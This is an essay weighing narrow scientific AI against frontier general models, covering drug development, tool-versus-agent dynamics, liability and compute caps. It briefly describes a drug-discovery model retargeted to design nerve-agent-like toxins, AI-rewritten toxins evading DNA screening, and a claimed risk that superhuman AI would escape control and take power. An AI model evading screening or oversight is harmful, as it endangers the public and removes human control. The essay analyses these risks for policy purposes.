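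In June 2025 Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 system had designed antibodies from scratch for 52 targets. The company tested at most 20 designs per target and, for half of the targets, found at least one that bound. This is the company's own account, and an antibody that binds to its target still needs much more development and testing before it could become a medicine.

In all these fields, scientists had already collected many precise measurements, and answers can be checked by experiment or observation. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public database over half a century. Such systems can also need little computing. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 general-purpose model.

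### Where general models caught up

Mathematics also seemed to suit narrow AI. In July 2024 DeepMind tested two systems on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

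A year later general models did better. A version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit, two sessions of four and a half hours each. The Olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so it was a general model with some specialisation.

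The specialist systems were still improving. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that also writes proofs in Lean, reached the gold standard in 2025 as well. In January 2026 mathematicians reported that GPT-5.2 and Aristotle had together settled a question about factorials that Paul Erdős and others had posed in the 1970s. GPT-5.2, a general model, produced the argument, and Aristotle turned it into a proof that a computer could check.

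Finance offers a more direct comparison. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, on text that was roughly half financial documents. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which had no special financial training, in a study published that year. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. GPT-4 was weaker at picking out the names of people and firms in financial documents, and a small model trained only for that task did best.

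Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 in 2023 on questions modelled on the American licensing exam for doctors. With carefully written instructions and no extra medical training, it scored 90.2%, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a general model to which Google had added medical training. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of that added training than about narrow AI.

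These comparisons are old by the standards of the field, and the two sides had unequal resources in both. GPT-4 probably took about 100 times as much computing to train as BloombergGPT. Neither study shows which approach does better with the same amount of computing, which a regulator deciding what to allow would want to know.

Medicine also involves more than answering exam questions. A Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without a narrow AI system. With the system, radiologists found 29% more cancers and the number of readings fell by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers also appeared between screenings (1.55 per thousand women against 1.76), according to results published in 2026, though the trial was designed only to show that the system was no worse.

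General models tend to do better than narrow ones on text tasks that need background knowledge. That covers most office work, including the programming that brings AI companies much of their revenue. A tool that only writes code still has to interpret a customer's vague request, which is why the best coding systems are general models with extra training. Narrow AI is a strong candidate to replace frontier AI in parts of science but a weak one for paid work in general.

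### A drug, step by step

Even in science, narrow systems cover only some steps. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 how long each stage of a typical drug programme takes. The table lists their estimates alongside what narrow AI can now contribute.

| Step | Years | What narrow systems do | What people or a general model still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a protein to act on | Not counted | Interpret genetic data, predict the protein's shape | Decide whether changing it would treat the disease |
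| Find molecules that bind to it | 1 | Search or generate candidates, predict binding | Make and test them |
| Improve the best ones | 3.5 | Predict toxicity and absorption, suggest ways to make them | Weigh one property against another, run experiments |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 | Flag likely problems | Run the tests |
| Clinical trials | 6.5 | Help read scans, select patients | Recruit and treat patients, judge the results |
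| Approval and launch | 1.5 | Little | Write and review the application |

The steps from finding molecules to improving them take 4.5 years. If narrow tools halved that, the programme would shrink from 13.5 years to 11.25. A far more capable general system that finished those steps instantly would cut it only to 9 years, because trials would take as long as before. So on these steps, a general system could save at most 2.25 years more than the narrow tools.

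Failure matters more than delay in drug development. In the 2010 estimates, about 12 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and the most drugs fail in mid-sized trials (phase II), where 34% succeed. When a drug fails there, the molecule usually does what its designers intended but the disease doesn't respond, so the mistake was made at the first step in the table. Raising phase II success to 50% would increase approvals from 12 to 17 per 100.

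So far, AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the choice of target. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs. Of the 24 that had finished phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to conclude much.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how far the specialised approach can go. Insilico Medicine used its software to pick the target and design the molecule, and went from target to a candidate for safety testing in about 18 months. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and short. Insilico's target-finding software also mines published papers, so this was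 not a purely narrow use of AI.

Choosing a target means connecting genetics, old trials and a lot of reading, which general models are good at. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse used a group of general-model agents called Robin to propose an existing eye drug, ripasudil, for a common cause of blindness. Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments, which were on cells. Narrow systems may help choose targets too. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to succeed, and AlphaGenome is designed to interpret genetic variants. A research programme with today's general models and better narrow tools might lose little by going without frontier AI, unless stronger models turned out to be much better at choosing targets.

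### Tools that become agents

The best-known objection to tool AI is that users won't leave it as a tool. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool recommends an action and waits for a person to approve it, while an agent acts without waiting. If the software needs one second to propose a trade and a person needs five minutes to approve it, the person accounts for more than 99% of the time, and a competitor who removes the person will win. Branwen adds that agents improve faster because they can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run, so even a company that wants only predictions has a reason to build one.

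Events since then mostly support him. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered questions. Over two weeks later an outside programmer published Auto-GPT, which fed the model's answers back to it as new instructions so that it could pursue a goal by itself. It worked badly, but AI companies now sell much better agents built on the same principle. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do.

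Scientist AI has the same weakness, since a user could ask which action would most probably achieve some goal, take that action, and ask again. Narrow AI is much less vulnerable to this. Running AlphaFold in a loop, for example, would only produce more protein structures. Narrowness is therefore a more reliable limit than lack of autonomy, because a user can add autonomy from outside but can't easily add knowledge that the system never learned.

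For general tools, the main reply is to make autonomy expensive. Suppose removing human approval would save a company $2 million a year but add a 4% yearly chance of an accident that costs other people $100 million. The company would remove human approval if it didn't have to pay for the accident, but keep it if it did, because the expected cost of $4 million a year would exceed the savings.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $30 million can lose only $30 million, so its expected loss is $1.2 million and it will take the risk. A law could fix this by requiring insurance, but nobody can insure against an accident that destroys a country. Aguirre relies on caps and prohibitions for harms that large.

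### Several narrow tools can make a general one

Another objection is that enough narrow tools, once joined, amount to a general system. Drexler made this point himself. How dangerous the combined system is depends on what joins the tools.

In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues published an early example called Coscientist, in which GPT-4 searched the web, read the manuals for laboratory robots, wrote code to control them and ran several chemical reactions. The system's generality came from GPT-4, since the robots and search tools were limited. With a chemist planning instead, the same tools would make a slower and much less worrying system.

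Aguirre favours systems built from several components that people can monitor. Some components could be opaque, but none would be close to artificial general intelligence, and they would communicate in ways people understand even if another way were faster. He admits this may take more engineering than training one huge model, but expects limits on computing to make the extra work worthwhile.

Those limits would have to count connected systems as one, or a company could split a forbidden system into permitted pieces. Aguirre proposes limiting how fast a whole system of connected networks can run. Chips could help enforce this if each had a built-in list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap cluster size. That should work for training, which needs very fast links among chips. But agents that only exchange text can do so over an ordinary internet connection, and a regulator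 would find it much harder to count them as one system.

### Drawing the line

A rule needs a definition of "narrow" or "tool" that companies can't argue their way around, but some cases are hard to classify. Driving a car sounds like a single task, but as Aguirre notes, doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. He also expects that under a cap, developers might use half their computing for a general model and half to make it superhuman in one field. Nobody could say whether the result was narrow or general.

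He would therefore keep fuzzy definitions out of the prohibitions and ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, which inspectors can measure. Very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have few places to check. But computing power is only a proxy for capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a fixed cap would permit a model that originally needed eight times the cap.

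The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and narrow systems might eventually fall under it. A cap that started at GPT-4's level and halved every eight months would take about 11 years to reach AlphaFold's. But specialised models are growing. Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, used roughly a tenth of GPT-4's computing, so the same cap would reach it in a little over two years. An exemption for scientific models would solve this but bring back the problem of definition.

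Autonomy may be easier to define than generality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as something a designer can choose separately from capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. The paper proposes that an independent body certify how autonomously an agent behaves. Certification could work for a product that runs on its developer's computers, but it could do little about a model that anyone can download and alter.

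### Narrow and dangerous

Some narrow tools are dangerous because they are good at their one task. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it produced designs for 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others predicted to be more toxic, though someone would still have had to make them.

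Biological tools raise the same problem. In September 2025 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. As a precaution, the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the models' training data. A month later, in a Microsoft-led study, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues described how AI tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening by companies selling synthetic DNA missed them. The researchers worked with those companies on a software fix, after which the screening caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

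In 2023 Jonas Sandbrink, who co-wrote the proposal for speeding up safer technologies, argued that language models and biological design tools pose different dangers. Language models might help more people cause harm by explaining steps that used to need training, while design tools might increase the worst harm a skilled person could cause. Replacing general models with narrow ones would reduce the first danger but not the second, so it could become a regrettable substitution if governments assumed that narrow models were safe.

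Several measures could reduce this danger. A developer can leave dangerous data out of a tool's training or offer the tool only to known laboratories, and DNA companies can screen orders whatever software the customer used. Frontier models can also operate design tools for people who lack the skill, so holding back general models would remove one source of the danger even if the tools remained. Compute caps would miss most of these tools because they are small, so they need separate rules.

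### A rival that keeps general AI

In the earlier two-country illustration, even a perfect substitute could not remove the rivalry gain. If one country limits itself to narrow tools and its rival does not, better narrow tools can still reduce that gain where they help defenders. For example, Aguirre wants a national programme to rewrite existing software in forms that developers can prove secure, with AI doing much of the work. A rival's capable agent would then find fewer holes to exploit.

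Aguirre also denies that the gain exists. He thinks nobody could control a superhuman general system, so the country that built one would lose power to it, and a race would only settle which country falls to superintelligence first. A government that believed this would stop without asking its rival to do the same, but one that thought its own engineers could keep control would still see a large gain. The argument therefore works only if both governments accept it. Aguirre does not rely on persuasion alone, since he also proposes that the United States and China agree to limits on computing, with strong verification.

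The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that auditors from each country would verify the pause by checking the other's data centres and chip factories. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places it could inspect, and China would have similar assurance about American chips. If the remaining 1.5% all went to one secret project, that project would have about a sixty-sixth of the computing power in the inspected sites. This would be a serious handicap, although a better training method could make up for part of it.

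Semafor's columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale because it needs leaders to set politics and greed aside. He also pointed out that current AI could support years of growth even if it stopped improving today, so agreeing to the plan would mean giving up less. Narrow systems would reduce that loss further, most of all in medicine, where people have the strongest reasons not to wait.

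### Would rules produce better narrow systems?

After the ozone treaty, patents on CFC substitutes more than doubled. Aguirre expects a cap on computing to have a similar effect, with companies that could no longer make models bigger spending their money on making small ones better and more specialised. He notes that the cost of running large models already pushes companies in this direction, and that they often produce small models by "distilling" larger ones, or training the small models on the larger ones' outputs. But if the larger models stop improving, companies could only distil from models at today's level.

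A limit on computing might lead companies to build general models more efficiently rather than turn to narrow AI. The closest thing to a test came when American export rules kept the best chips from Chinese companies. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 of the weaker chips that Nvidia made to comply with those rules. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far below what was usual for such a capable model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, and DeepSeek might have sought efficiency anyway. But instead of turning to narrow systems during the shortage, it made a general model more cheaply, much as a refrigerator maker short of CFCs might first try to use less in each machine.

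A rule encourages substitutes for whatever it restricts or penalizes. A cap on computing power makes large models harder to build, so it encourages efficiency. Liability for autonomous systems would encourage products that keep a person in charge. Neither directly encourages narrow AI, and a company could satisfy both with a small general model that needs a person's approval to act.

Several economists think governments should steer AI more deliberately. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that nothing in the technology forces it towards replacing people, and that economic incentives and the culture of computer science have biased research that way. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Social Europe), calls for public investment in AI that complements human abilities. Such AI would still often be general, since a good assistant has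 to understand many kinds of request, so these arguments favour tool AI more than narrow AI.

Narrow scientific systems are often limited by a lack of data. AlphaFold was developed without a ban to prompt it, but it could learn from half a century of publicly funded measurements, and a competition had been comparing predictions with real structures since 1994. A DNA model or a drug-toxicity model needs comparable data and tests, and firms have little reason to pay for measurements that their competitors can use. DuPont could expect to sell HFC-134a once governments restricted CFCs, but nobody will earn a comparable return on a public database. Governments that wanted narrow AI to take over more of frontier AI's scientific work would therefore have to pay for the measurements themselves, starting years before they needed the result.
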